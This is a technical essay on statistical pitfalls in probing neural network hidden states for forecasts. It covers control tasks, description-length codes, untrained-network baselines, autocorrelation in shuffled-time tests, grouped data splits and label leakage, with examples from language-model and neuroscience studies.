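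*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) showed that controlling the labels and controlling the representations are equivalent as long as the control is random. It recommended using such a control instead of judging a probe by its raw loss.

The defence of memorising is weaker for forecasts. Knowing that "dog" is a noun is part of knowing English, wherever that knowledge is stored. But if a probe has memorised what follows each scene, the probe is making the prediction, and we learn little about the network from its success.

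Testing on new material is a simpler way to deal with memorising. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which probes language models for how many times a letter appears in a word, argues that control tasks do not apply to its experiment because none of the test words are in the training data. A probe can't use memorised labels for words it wasn't trained on. The same reasoning applies to a forecasting probe tested on entirely new videos.

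A control task does not detect a probe that calculates the forecast itself. A probe that adds velocity to position works well on new videos and would also pass a control task. If every scene had a random label, position and velocity would not help predict it, so the control score would be close to chance and the selectivity high. Barez and colleagues describe high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property. This is too generous for forecasts, because the hidden state in this example encodes only the present. To detect calculation, a researcher has to give the same kind of probe the position and velocity directly and check whether adding the hidden states improves its predictions.

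### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a measure of how hard a probe has to work. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. She sends a small first block without compression. Both then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses its predictions to encode the next block, which costs few bits wherever the probe gave the right label a high probability. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue. The total is

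L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(label | hidden state)

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and the sum runs over all later labels, each with the probability from the probe trained on the blocks before it.

Two hidden states that lead to the same final accuracy can have very different code lengths. Suppose a probe is trained to predict 1,000 yes/no outcomes, half of them "yes". It ends up giving each of its answers a probability of 0.9 and being right nine times out of ten, so each outcome takes 0.47 bits to encode instead of 1. If the probe needs 100 examples to reach that accuracy and is no better than a coin toss before that, the code takes 100 + 900 × 0.47, or about 520 bits. If it needs 800 examples, the code takes about 890 bits.

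Voita and Titov tried this on Hewitt and Liang's tagging tasks, using the two-layer probe with low selectivity. On ELMo's lowest layer, which has no information about the sentence around a word, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). But the code was longer for the random tags (302 kilobits) than for the real ones (173 kilobits). On the next layer up, accuracy was 91.9% on the random tags and 97.5% on the real ones, and the code lengths were 515 and 96 kilobits. When they repeated the test on the lowest layer with ten probe designs, accuracy was misleading for eight of them and code length for none.

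They also tried a second code, which sends the probe's weights explicitly and counts the bits needed to encode them at the required precision, and got much the same results. So needing little data and needing few parameters both seem to reflect the same strong regularity in the hidden states. This comes close to the definition of ease that Pimentel and colleagues wanted.

For forecasts, a code length must still be compared with the right reference. Voita and Titov report compression relative to a code that treats all labels as equally likely, which is far too weak a reference when base rates or persistence can predict the outcomes. In the earlier example of hourly rain, that code would need 1,000 bits for 1,000 hours. Using the base rate would reduce this to about 720, and using the present hour's weather to about 570. A probe with a code length of 575 bits would therefore compress the outcomes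 by more than 40% without forecasting anything beyond persistence. A short code also doesn't rule out the possibility that the probe is calculating the forecast itself, since adding velocity to position is an easy rule to learn.

### Keeping position, time and group in the control

In a forecasting study, the shortcut is often the time since a video began, the step in a chain of reasoning or the kind of task, rather than the identity of a word. The control labels should then be random in every respect except the one the researcher wants to test.

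In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) had two language models reason step by step through questions from 25 tasks and saved the hidden state at each token of the reasoning. They then patched each state into a run where the model had to answer the same question immediately, and recorded whether the answer was correct. They used a linear probe to predict that result from the saved state alone. The probe's target is the result of an experiment on the state rather than a later event in the text, but the controls would work equally well for a forecast.

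Patches from early in the reasoning succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could do well just by estimating how far into the reasoning a state occurs. It could also do well just by distinguishing easy questions from hard ones.

Mehrafarin and Konstas used two controls, each with the same probe design as the real task:

- The *origin control* gives all states at a position, such as the 40th token, one fixed random label. The labels preserve the overall success rate. This is Hewitt and Liang's control task with positions in place of words.
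- The *within-position control* takes the real labels of all states at the 40th token and shuffles them among the questions. Each position keeps its exact success rate, but which questions succeed there becomes random.

| Average AUROC over 25 tasks | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real labels | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Origin control | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Within-position control | 0.552 | 0.532 |
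| Selectivity, origin | 0.221 | 0.197 |
| Selectivity, within-position | 0.284 | 0.263 |

Positive selectivity against the origin control shows that the probe's performance doesn't come only from identifying positions and storing an arbitrary label for each. Positive selectivity against the within-position control shows that the probe does more than predict each position's real success rate, so it must be separating successes from failures at the same position. Within-position selectivity was positive for all 50 probes, with means of 0.284 and 0.263. Position is a minor shortcut here and accounts for about 0.05 of the 0.34 by which the LLaMA probes beat guessing.

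The origin control is the stricter of the two in this study, probably because its labels depend entirely on position, whereas real success rates depend on it only partly. For one Qwen probe, on a task about judging causes, the origin selectivity was slightly negative (−0.021) and the within-position selectivity was only 0.042. That probe's AUROC was 0.524, barely above chance, so it had little predictive performance to explain.

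Neither control accounts for question difficulty, so a probe that recognised easy questions could pass both tests. Mehrafarin and Konstas always scored probes on questions that were not in the training data, which rules out memorising particular questions but not recognising easy ones. Shuffling the labels among the states of each question would test whether the probe does this. Patches taken at a number might also succeed more often than patches taken at a comma. A control with one random label per token, as in Hewitt and Liang's original design, would show how well the probe could exploit that difference.

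Shuffling labels within a group works only if the outcome varies within it. If the probe predicts whether the final answer will be correct, every state in a chain of reasoning has the same label, so shuffling within the chain changes nothing and the control probe will score exactly as well as the real one. The researcher then has to shuffle labels between whole chains, among questions of similar difficulty.

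*Refit the Probe* (2026) uses this kind of control on small networks that have to track a changing state, giving each input sequence the complete series of labels from another. The labels keep their relation to position and to one another but lose their relation to the input. Average control accuracy stayed within a quarter of a percentage point of the accuracy expected from position alone, while the real probes were right at least 93.8% of the time. Keeping sequences whole is especially important when outcomes change slowly, because scrambling their order also destroys their autocorrelation.

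When the outcome is a quantity, researchers often compare errors instead of accuracies. In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) trained probes to predict the coordinates and populations of cities and countries from the hidden states of their names. They trained a control probe on randomly permuted targets and computed 1 − (probe's error / control's error), which is a skill score with the control as the reference. The control has nothing to learn beyond the average target, so it can at best match the base rate. A forecasting probe could therefore score well just by predicting that the current value will persist.

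The score also improves if the control probe does badly. When linear probes were tested on the populations of countries, GPT-2 had the best score of six models, 0.372, even though its actual error was the largest, because its control error was even larger. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) avoids this by training one control probe per target and using its error as the reference for every model. The control probe is trained on the true state of the simulated system instead of any model's hidden states.

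### Untrained networks

Another control keeps the labels and the probe but replaces the network with a copy that has random weights. If the probe does equally well on the copy, its score doesn't depend on anything the network learned.

Probes often score about as well on an untrained network as on a trained one. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) probed a network that had learned to design molecules and an untrained copy of it. For drug-likeness, the main property of interest, probes scored 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on the untrained one, and the trained network led by no more than 0.036 on any property. Only the trained network could generate good molecules, so it had clearly learned something that the probes didn't detect. A tie with an untrained network therefore means the probe gives no evidence of learned structure, but it doesn't show that there is none.

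*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should treat the comparison with untrained copies of the model as a formal significance test. A single untrained copy may happen to be unusually good or bad, so the test needs the spread over several. In the paper, some probing findings disappeared under such a test and others shrank considerably. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers showed a dead salmon photographs of people in a brain scanner and found "significant" responses using the standard analysis of the time.

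The result of a random-weights control depends on which weights are random. Voita and Titov randomised the weights above ELMo's lowest layer but kept the trained word vectors, and a probe still tagged parts of speech with 95.7% accuracy, compared with 97.8% for the trained model. Li and colleagues randomised all of GPT-2, and the multilayer probe's score fell from 94.01% to 47.89%. The networks differ in other ways, but the trained word vectors probably explain most of the contrast. A control that keeps them tests what training added above the level of single words, while randomising them as well tests everything training added. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) includes both versions. For testing forecasting in a video model, the closer match would be a copy with a trained encoder and an untrained predictor.

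Description length helps here too. In Voita and Titov's comparison, probes on the trained model's features are 2.1 points more accurate than probes on random features, but the difference in code length is much larger, 192 kilobits against 294. Probes can often reach similar accuracy from random features, but they need more data.

Kutluozen and colleagues explain why untrained networks do so well. Each unit in a random network computes an arbitrary, bumpy function of the input. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of these functions, and with enough of them, such a sum can approximate almost any sufficiently smooth target. For any error a researcher is willing to tolerate, a linear probe with at most that error almost certainly exists if the network is wide enough.

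If the future is a smooth function of the input, as it is for the rolling ball, a linear probe on a wide enough random network can therefore forecast it. Restricting the probe to be linear doesn't prevent this, because the random network supplies the nonlinear functions and the probe only has to combine them. But the theorem shows only that a suitable probe exists. A researcher may not be able to find it with a limited number of examples, and real networks may not be wide enough.

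Kutluozen and colleagues checked this with DINOv3, an image model from Meta whose output has 768 numbers. They trained linear probes to recover the positions of people and animals in drawn scenes. The probes reached an R² of 0.88 on the trained model and 0.33 on an untrained one, so 768 random features were not enough. But the probes used a fixed penalty on large weights, which lowers the score of random features more because they vary less. When they chose the penalty by cross-validation, the untrained score doubled to 0.66. An untrained baseline is a fair comparison only if the researcher tunes its probe separately.

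The choice of readout can also change the measured gain from pretraining. In *Self-supervised behavior encoders rarely beat a training-free baseline* (2026), pretraining hBehaveMAE, a network for analysing recorded movement, raised its score on one benchmark by 4.3 points with a linear classifier as the readout and by 2.7 points with a readout that also used information over time. On another benchmark, the gains were 16.2 and 13.9 points respectively.

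Kutluozen and colleagues suggest also running the probe in reverse, to measure how much of the variation in the hidden states the target can predict. In their simulation, the target explained 99% of the variation in a trained network with 1,024 units but only about 20% in a random one, although ordinary probes did equally well on both. For DINOv3, the figures were 18% and 2%. A general-purpose model represents many other things, so a low figure doesn't mean that it lacks the information. But a much higher figure than in the untrained copy is good evidence that training led the network to devote more of its hidden states to the target.

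Even in a fair comparison, a probe may forecast better from the trained network than from its untrained copy for either of two reasons. Training may have taught the network to predict the future, or only to represent the present more clearly, which gives the probe better information to extrapolate from. A researcher can partly separate these explanations by probing both networks for the present state as well as the future one, as Zhang and colleagues did with their robot controllers. For the rolling ball, the present state has to include velocity, because if training improved only the network's representation of velocity, the probe will locate the ball no better now but much better two seconds ahead.

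## When is a shuffled-time baseline a fair comparison?

A control task randomises the labels, but in forecasting studies researchers often randomise time instead. They leave the hidden states in order, shuffle the outcomes, refit the probe and record its score. They repeat this many times to get a shuffled-time baseline, and call the real score significant if fewer than 5% of the shuffled scores are at least as high.

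Scrambling the outcomes removes every kind of structure in time, so beating the baseline shows only that some structure was there. In the hourly rain example, predicting from the present hour's weather alone gave an AUROC of 0.75. Scrambled outcomes would give about 0.5, and over a thousand hours hardly any scramble would come close to 0.75, so persistence is enough to beat the baseline.

More seriously, a probe trained on a hidden state unrelated to the outcome can beat the shuffled-time baseline, as long as the state and the outcome both change slowly.

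### Why slow series seem related

Suppose one unit of a hidden state and an outcome are both first-order autoregressive series. Each new value is ρ times the previous value plus fresh noise, with ρ = 0.9 for both. The two series are independent, and a researcher computes their correlation over n = 1,000 steps. If the steps within each series were independent, the variance of that correlation would be 1/n. For these series it is

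(1/n) × (1 + ρ²)/(1 − ρ²)

The second factor is 1.81/0.19, or about 9.5, so the 1,000 steps have an effective sample size of only about 105 independent steps. The standard deviation of the correlation is therefore 3.1 times what an ordinary test assumes. The test's 5% threshold, nominally 1.96 standard deviations from zero, is actually only 0.64 away, and the correlation between two unrelated series will cross it 53% of the time.

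Shuffling one series doesn't fix the false positives, because it removes that series' autocorrelation. The shuffled correlations have a standard deviation of about 0.03, while real correlations between unrelated series have one of about 0.10. A researcher who tests a real correlation against the shuffled ones therefore still gets a false positive about half the time. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the ratio of the two variances, about 9.5, does not depend on n.

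*Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation* gives a formula for other patterns of autocorrelation:

effective n = n / Σ ρ_x(k) ρ_y(k)

where the sum runs over all time shifts k, positive and negative, and ρ_x(k) and ρ_y(k) are the autocorrelations of the two series at that shift. Because the formula multiplies them, a slow series causes trouble only when the other series is slow too. If both have ρ = 0.5, 1,000 steps count as 600 and the false-positive rate is about 13%.

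The researcher has to estimate the autocorrelations from the same data, which is hard when they last a long time. The procedure in *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series* can produce a negative variance estimate, and it then uses 1/n instead, the value for series with no autocorrelation.

A probe is more vulnerable than a single correlation because it can combine many slow series to fit the outcome. Harris (2020), in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, simulated ten slowly drifting neurons over 200 trials and used linear regression to "predict" an unrelated behaviour from them. The standard test found a significant relationship in all 1,000 simulations. A language model's hidden state has thousands of dimensions, so a probe has far more series to combine than this regression did.

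### Bitcoin, attention and action values

Neuroscientists have studied this problem more than AI researchers have, and with real data. Meijer (2021), in *Neurons in the mouse brain correlate with cryptocurrency price*, compared the firing rate of each of 40,010 neurons in 58 mice, minute by minute, with the price of Bitcoin at the time. The correlation was significant for 70.5% of neurons. A series of independent random numbers correlated significantly with only 4.9%, as the formula above predicts. When Meijer tested significance by shuffling the price instead, 41.5% of neurons still correlated significantly with it.

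Shuffling can also mislead researchers about the kind of structure they have found. In studies of visual attention, participants see a flash and then, after a variable delay, a faint target. Researchers plot accuracy against the delay and test for regular waves by shuffling the time stamps. Many have concluded that attention switches between objects 3 to 8 times a second.

Brookshire (2022), in *Putative rhythms in attentional switching can be explained by aperiodic temporal structure*, simulated attention experiments in which accuracy wandered at random, without any rhythm. Two influential analyses that shuffle the data in time found a rhythm in 46% and 83.5% of the simulated experiments. The rate fell to 4.4% when Brookshire instead compared the data with simulated series that had the same autocorrelation but no rhythm. Four published studies had reported 11 significant rhythms in 23 time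 courses, and none of the 11 remained significant under this comparison.

Attention may still be rhythmic, since the stricter test misses most weak or slow rhythms. But shuffling removed all structure in time, so beating the shuffled data was not evidence for rhythm in particular. Likewise, a probe that beats a shuffled-time baseline may have found some structure in time other than a forecast.

A dispute about "action-value" neurons is closer to probing. Many neuroscientists believe that neurons in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, represent how much reward an animal expects from each available action. They look for neurons whose firing follows the expected reward of one action but not the other. *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* (Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein, 2018) tested this analysis on simulated neurons. The analysis identified 42% of the neurons that encoded action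 values, but also 42% of those whose firing rates followed a random walk, where chance would be a little under 10%.

Real neurons from unrelated experiments gave similar results. The analysis classified 36% of neurons from a monkey's motor cortex and 23% of those from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats as encoding the action values of a simulated learner. Doubling the number of trials did not reduce the errors. For random walks, more trials should increase them, because the significance threshold shrinks while the spurious correlations do not.

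### Better ways to break the link

A fair baseline should keep the structure that each series has by itself and break only the link between them. Four procedures come closer to this than a full shuffle:

| Procedure | Keeps | Breaks | Fails with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular shift: slide the outcomes along by some number of steps and wrap the end round to the start | Nearly all the autocorrelation | The alignment of hidden states with outcomes | Trends, which turn into a jump at the join; short series, which allow few distinct shifts |
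| Block permutation: cut the outcomes into runs of consecutive steps and reorder the runs | Structure within a run | The alignment, and anything slower than a run | Runs shorter than the series' memory; trends |
| Session swap: pair the hidden states of one episode with the outcomes of another | The whole outcome series, including trends and typical timing | The link to that particular episode | Few episodes; episodes that differ in kind |
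| Matched simulation: fit a simple model to the outcomes and generate new ones from it | The average, the spread and the fitted autocorrelation | Everything the simple model leaves out | Trends, jumps and long memory |

Circular shifts did badly in Harris's simulations. Unless a series ends where it began, wrapping it creates a jump, which makes the shifted data harder to predict and the real data look better than they should. Harris's alternative, the linear shift, avoids wrapping. It measures how well a central segment of one series can be predicted from the simultaneous segment of the other, then repeats this with the 38 segments shifted 1 to 19 steps earlier or later. If the simultaneous segment predicts better than all 38 others, the result is significant at the 5% level. That level is guaranteed only if at least one series is stationary, meaning that its statistics do not depend on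 the time since the start. The test gave false positives in under 3% of simulations with unrelated series, and it detected real relationships in 89% to 100%. With this test, 4.2% of neurons in Meijer's data were still significantly correlated with Bitcoin's price.

If a probe predicts the outcome ten steps ahead, a shift of ten steps in one direction pairs each hidden state with the present outcome, which is usually easier to decode. The shifted score is then higher than the real score, and the linear shift test will miss a genuine forecast. Shifts should also move the whole hidden state together. Lang, La Camera and Fontanini (2023) note in *Temporal progression along discrete coding states during decision-making* that shifting each neuron's activity separately preserves its autocorrelation but destroys the neurons' joint activity, while moving segments of simultaneous activity does the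 opposite. A probe usually depends on combinations of units, so shifting each unit separately makes the baseline too low.

**Block permutation** shuffles whole runs of consecutive steps, and its false-positive rate depends on their length. For the two series with ρ = 0.9, runs of 10 steps would cut that rate from 53% to about 13%, and runs of 100 steps would cut it to about 6%. But 1,000 steps contain only ten runs of 100, and shuffling them would still break up a trend across the whole recording. Shuffling *within* each run keeps only the run's average and destroys the order inside it. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein found that an earlier study's version of this method still misclassified random-walk neurons.

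**Swapping sessions** is the most useful of these for probing, because researchers usually have many documents or episodes. Harris defines a correlation between two time series as a relationship that holds across repeats of the whole experiment, rather than across moments within one. Hidden states should therefore predict their own episode's outcomes better than other episodes' outcomes. Harris recommends at least five episodes, which can be paired in 5! = 120 ways. Meijer used prices from other dates in the same way, and the share of "Bitcoin neurons" dropped to 5.6%. When Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein compared recordings from rats with action values from other sessions, the share of apparent action-value neurons dropped from 32% to 3.6%. The test was also less sensitive, identifying 29% of the simulated neurons that really encoded action values, down from 42%.

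Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, replied that swapping sessions can be too strict a test. In their experiments the better option changed sides about every 40 trials, so the action values of two sessions often rose and fell together, and those from a swapped session partly matched the real ones. Even so, they found more action-value neurons than expected by chance in several brain areas, including the striatum. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein were right about the flaw in the standard analysis, but that flaw does not show that action-value neurons don't exist.

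The strictness of swapping episodes is mostly an advantage for testing forecasting probes. If a robot always grasps the cup about three seconds into an episode, a swapped episode also contains a grasp at about the right time, so a probe that has learned only the usual timing will not beat the baseline. *Refit the Probe* used the same idea, giving each sequence the labels of another. But swapping is too lenient when episodes differ in difficulty or length, so researchers should swap only among similar episodes.

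**Matched simulation** is common in climate research. *Tropical volcanoes synchronize eastern Canada with Northern Hemisphere millennial temperature variability* generated 1,000 random series for each real one, with the same one-step autocorrelation, and correlated the random series with each other to see how large a correlation could arise by chance. For a probe, simulating the outcomes is easier than simulating the hidden states, because hidden states contain thousands of numbers that vary together in ways a simple model would miss.

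The weakness of this method is its model, which in Brookshire's simulated series matched the autocorrelation at one step only. When the simulated experiments ran for twice as long, the false-positive rate rose from about 4% to 22%. Randomising the phases of a series' component waves keeps its autocorrelation at every shift, but this also inflated false positives in Harris's simulations. It did not in Shin and colleagues' simulations, probably because their neurons fluctuated around a constant average, while Harris's drifted from one level to another over a session.

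When the researcher controls the outcomes, for instance by generating the random events in a simulated game, the best baseline comes from drawing new events by the same rule. Harris calls this the pseudosession method. It needs no assumption about autocorrelation and works with a single session. If the events depend on what the agent did earlier, simple redrawing doesn't work. *Conditional Randomization Tests for Behavioral and Neural Time Series* (Harris and Miller, 2023) describes a version for that case.

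### A valid test still allows persistence

These procedures all control for hidden states that are unrelated to the outcome, but not for hidden states that contain information only about the present. If a network's hidden states encode that it is raining now, they will predict the next hour's rain better than they predict rain from another week, and the network will pass even a perfect session swap.

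A test for foresight has to hold the present fixed. For the rain sequence, the researcher could shuffle hidden states only among hours with the same weather. This would preserve information about the current weather but remove the warning sign from the earlier example, if the hidden states contain it. Video frames are rarely identical, so this method works for video only if the researcher can define which moments count as having the same present.

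Harris discusses the general problem of testing whether two series are related beyond what a third explains, and calls it much harder than testing for independence. Swapping sessions does not work because the third series is related to both of the others. Harris's approximate solution compares several repeats of the experiment, but it requires that whatever the third series leaves unexplained be unrelated to the measured activity at every time. Forecasts usually don't meet this condition. For example, the weather at eleven does not explain an unexpected shower at noon, but the hidden states at noon will encode the shower because it is then part of the present.

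A simpler approach is to train on some episodes and measure, in each of the others, how much the hidden states reduce the error of a calibrated persistence forecast. If the episodes are independent, these reductions are too, so an ordinary test of whether their average is above zero is valid even when things change slowly within an episode.

### Shuffled and contiguous splits

That approach works only if the training and test sets share no episodes. Researchers often pool all time steps and assign them to the training or test set at random. If steps 101 and 103 of an episode are in the training set, a probe can do well on step 102 by matching it to those steps and repeating their outcomes.

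*What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) showed how much this can matter. The paper studied brain scores, which measure how well a language model's hidden states predict the brain activity of people reading or hearing the same text. An influential earlier study had used random splits and found that OpenAI's GPT2-XL had the best score of 43 language models. In the main dataset, participants read passages of three or four sentences and had one brain scan after each sentence, so a random split put sentences from the same passage in both the training and test sets.

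Feghhi and colleagues built a competing model that used no information about language. They gave each sentence a feature set to 1 for that sentence and 0 for all others, then blurred the features within each passage so that neighbouring sentences shared them. A regression on these features can predict a test sentence's scan only by blending the scans of its neighbours in the training set. In effect, this is a persistence forecast that uses later scans as well as earlier ones.

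With shuffled splits, these features beat GPT2-XL in both of the dataset's experiments and accounted for 81.5% of what GPT2-XL explained in one experiment and 62.7% in the other. When Feghhi and colleagues instead kept each passage entirely on one side of the split, the ranking of GPT2-XL's layers reversed, with correlations between the two sets of layer scores of −0.929 in one experiment and −0.764 in the other. Early and late layers scored best with shuffled splits, while middle layers scored best when passages were kept whole. A researcher who used the shuffled scores to choose which layers to study would have picked some of the worst ones.

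Shuffled splits distorted the results more in some datasets than in others. In a dataset of people listening to stories, with a scan every two seconds, the features with no linguistic content scored 103.6 times as high as GPT2-XL under shuffled splits. When whole stories were held out, GPT2-XL did no better than chance. In recordings from electrodes on the brain, the layer scores from the two kinds of split agreed fairly well (r = 0.622). Feghhi and colleagues suggest that such recordings may have less autocorrelation than brain scans. In a later, larger assessment, Hadidi, Feghhi and Song concluded that shuffled splits had contributed to influential but spurious findings, though many studies in the field avoid such splits.

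Sentences in a passage also share a topic, so the blurred features correlate with meaning, as Feghhi and colleagues acknowledge. But these features carry no information about a new passage, so their success with shuffled splits must come from the split. Holding out whole passages still leaves some shortcuts. An untrained GPT2-XL still predicted brain activity, and sentence length and position accounted for nearly all of what it explained.

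Some splits called "contiguous" are weaker controls than holding out whole passages. In their paper on *LITcoder*, a software library for predicting brain activity, Binhuraib, Gao and Ivanova (2025) compared three ways of splitting recordings of people listening to a story. Shuffled splits gave much higher scores than contiguous ones, and trimming the time points next to each boundary lowered the scores further. Trimming removes the influence of close neighbours, but the training and test blocks still came from the same continuous recording, so a drift lasting the whole recording could affect both.

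Harris's simulations suggest that such drifts matter a lot. This is how often unrelated neural activity improved predictions on the test trials, for a behaviour that switched between two values and for one that drifted continuously:

| How the trials were split | Switching behaviour | Drifting behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 100% | 100% |
| Into blocks of consecutive trials | 54% | 92% |
| Into blocks, training only on earlier ones | 1% | 61% |

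A test block in the middle of a session has training data on both sides, so the regression can simply interpolate. Training only on earlier blocks prevents this. It nearly solved the problem for the switching behaviour, but a steady drift can still be predictable if it continues in the same direction for long enough.

### Tokens in a document, steps in an episode

Text has the same problem as brain scans. *Open reviews* (2025), a collection of published peer reviews, lists natural language among the kinds of data in which shuffled splits make test samples correlate with training samples. The correlation may be stronger in hidden states than in the text itself, because attention carries information forward from earlier tokens, and nearby tokens share most of their context.

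Researchers should therefore split the data by whole document or episode, keeping all its tokens or steps on one side. Answers sampled from the same prompt should also stay together, as should overlapping clips from one video. If the probe has settings to tune, such as the strength of a penalty on large weights, researchers should choose them on a separate set of whole documents, as Feghhi and colleagues did with passages.

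If there is only one long document or episode, the researcher should train on the earlier part and test on the later part, with a gap between them. A probe that predicts k steps ahead has training targets up to k steps after its last training input, so a gap shorter than k puts some of those targets inside the test block. The gap should also be long enough for the autocorrelation to fade. With ρ = 0.9, the autocorrelation takes 29 steps to fall below 0.05, so a probe that predicts 10 steps ahead needs a gap of about 40. To check whether the split still leaks, the researcher can train a probe on features that encode only nearness in time, like those of Feghhi and colleagues. Binhuraib and colleagues build such features by setting the similarity of time points i and j to exp(−|i − j|/ℓ), where ℓ controls how quickly the similarity fades. If this probe beats the base rate on the test block,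 the gap is too short or the whole recording is drifting.

Even with a clean split, tokens from the same chain of reasoning are not independent. Suppose a probe reads 500 tokens from each of 200 chains and predicts whether the final answer will be correct. There are 100,000 hidden states but only 200 outcomes. If the probe is right 80% of the time, and is either right or wrong throughout a given chain, the standard error of its accuracy is 2.8 percentage points. Treating every token as independent would give 0.13 points, and a one-point lead over the baseline would look highly significant when it could easily be chance. Maheshwari avoided this mistake by resampling whole videos. For a target that changes within a chain, such as the word three positions ahead, the effective sample size is between the number of chains and the number of tokens. Resampling whole chains gives a reasonable error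 bar without having to calculate that size.

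## How can the answer leak into a probing experiment?

Label leakage occurs when an outcome reaches the probe by a route that bypasses the representation under test. Keeping each document entirely on one side of a split stops the probe from copying the outcomes of neighbouring steps, but an outcome can still leak through the text in the probe's window, the choice of examples, the choice of layer, or the judge that supplied the labels.

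Shuffling the labels does not reveal most leaks. If the prompt contains the answer, shuffling breaks the link between that answer and the label. A control probe trained on the shuffled labels then performs at chance, as it would if the real probe had found a forecast.

### Text that already contains the answer

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, trained probes to predict whether a language model's forecast of a news event would be right. One question asked which court would hold the first hearing of a rapper charged with a terror offence. The models reasoned in writing before answering, and the probes had access to everything up to the final answer. GLM-4.7-Flash's reasoning often contained a draft of the answer, so in those cases the probe was assessing an answer the model had already written instead of anticipating one.

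On all 2,960 test responses, the probe had an AUROC of 0.768, compared with 0.669 for the model's stated confidence. On the 423 responses that had a usable statement of confidence and no drafted answer, the probe's lead shrank from 0.099 to 0.055 (95% interval −0.006 to 0.111). A smaller sample also widens the interval, so the drafts may not have caused the larger lead, but the evidence for any lead is now weak. In GLM-4.5-Air, the leak was a probability stated partway through the model's reasoning. Removing the affected responses left 1,747, and on these the lead was 0.110, slightly more than the 0.092 on the full set.

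A text-only baseline helps here only if it is given as much text as the probe. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) had a model follow a group conversation, reason about it, and decide whether to speak or stay silent. Before the reasoning began, a probe for the decision had an AUROC of 0.664, and a classifier given only the conversation had an AUROC of 0.631. The probe's AUROC stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 for the first three quarters of the reasoning, then rose to 0.976 at the end.

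Mendi and Bent conclude that the decision forms late in the reasoning. But by the end the model may have written something like "so I should stay silent", and the baseline did not include the reasoning. They raise this problem for another probe, which predicted the model's stated reason for speaking, and it seems to apply equally here. Comparing the probe with a classifier that is also given the reasoning would show how much the hidden states add.

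Sometimes the first word of a response is enough to reveal the outcome a probe is meant to forecast. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, probed models at the last token of the prompt for whether they would refuse a question or answer it wrongly. Refusals from one of them, Qwen3-1.7B, nearly always open with "As of my knowledge cutoff". In a sample of 30 refusals and 30 wrong answers, all the refusals and three of the wrong answers began with a typical refusal opening, so the first word alone could have been used to classify 57 of the 60 correctly. This isn't strictly a leak, but the probe is mostly predicting the next word, as Kazei recognises. The model's own probabilities for that word would be a suitable baseline.

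### Variants of one problem on both sides of the split

In many datasets, two versions of a maths problem with different numbers are separate examples, and so are two answers a model gave to the same question. Suppose a model answers half the questions correctly 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. If a random split puts answers to every question in both the training and test sets, a probe can memorise which questions the model usually answers correctly and predict whether an answer is correct with 90% accuracy. The same probe would be right 50% of the time on new questions.

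As with documents and episodes, the remedy is a grouped split, which keeps related examples together. The group should be the largest unit whose members share content. Mendi and Bent's dataset has about 173,000 decision points from some 16,000 conversations, which are based on 11,498 source scenarios. With about 15 decision points per scenario, a random split would put points from almost every scenario in both the training and test sets. Even a split by conversation could separate two conversations based on the same scenario.

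Finding the groups is harder when nobody has recorded them. Sarfati and colleagues found 429 cases in which question numbers recurred across parts of their dataset, but the two questions were different in every case. They point out that this check would have missed a question that appeared twice in different words. To find reworded duplicates, a researcher has to compare meanings, for example with a language model as judge.

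### Examples chosen by their outcome

Researchers often collect examples of each outcome separately, and the two collections may differ in ways besides the outcome. In Mendi and Bent's mixed test set, the moments for speaking came from reconstructed scenarios, while many of the moments for silence came from ordinary background dialogue. A probe could score well by recognising the kind of conversation. Mendi and Bent therefore also tested the probe within each type of scenario, where it did little better than the text-only baseline when applied before the reasoning.

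Filtering can have the same effect. To compare refusals with wrong answers, Kazei left out the questions that Qwen3-1.7B answered correctly. All 147 refusals were to questions about matters after the model's training cutoff, the date its training data ends, but 156 of the 402 wrong answers were to questions about earlier matters. A probe that detected only whether a question was about something recent would therefore have an AUROC of 0.69. When Kazei repeated the test on recent questions alone, the probe's lead over a classifier based on the question's words rose from 7.4 to 9.6 percentage points, so recency does not explain the lead. The filter still makes the task somewhat artificial, because nobody using the probe would know in advance that the model would not answer correctly.

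Balancing the classes can also leak the answer. In Mendi and Bent's data, speaking is the right decision at only about 13% of decision points. Each of these points would have to appear nearly seven times to make up half the dataset. If the researcher copies them before splitting the data, almost every such point in the test set will have an identical copy in the training set. The safe order is to split the data first, then balance only the training set.

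### Labels from a judge

Many studies use a language model to label outcomes, and the labels then depend on what that model is shown. Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, used a probe to predict whether Llama-3.3-70B would respond to a request with a clarifying question or with an answer. Other language models received the prompt, the response, and a note on what the item was meant to test, and labelled the response by majority vote.

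Jalal-Kamali had the judges label 216 responses again. They reproduced 96.3% of the original labels with the same instructions, but only 86.6% without the note. The note therefore influenced about a tenth of the labels. The probe had no access to the note, but the prompt probably contains much of the same information, so a probe could predict both what the model did and what the judges expected to find. The difference was 6.9 points for the type of item in the probing experiment, compared with 16.7 points for another type. Since a clarifying question is also fairly easy to recognise, the effect on the probe was probably small.

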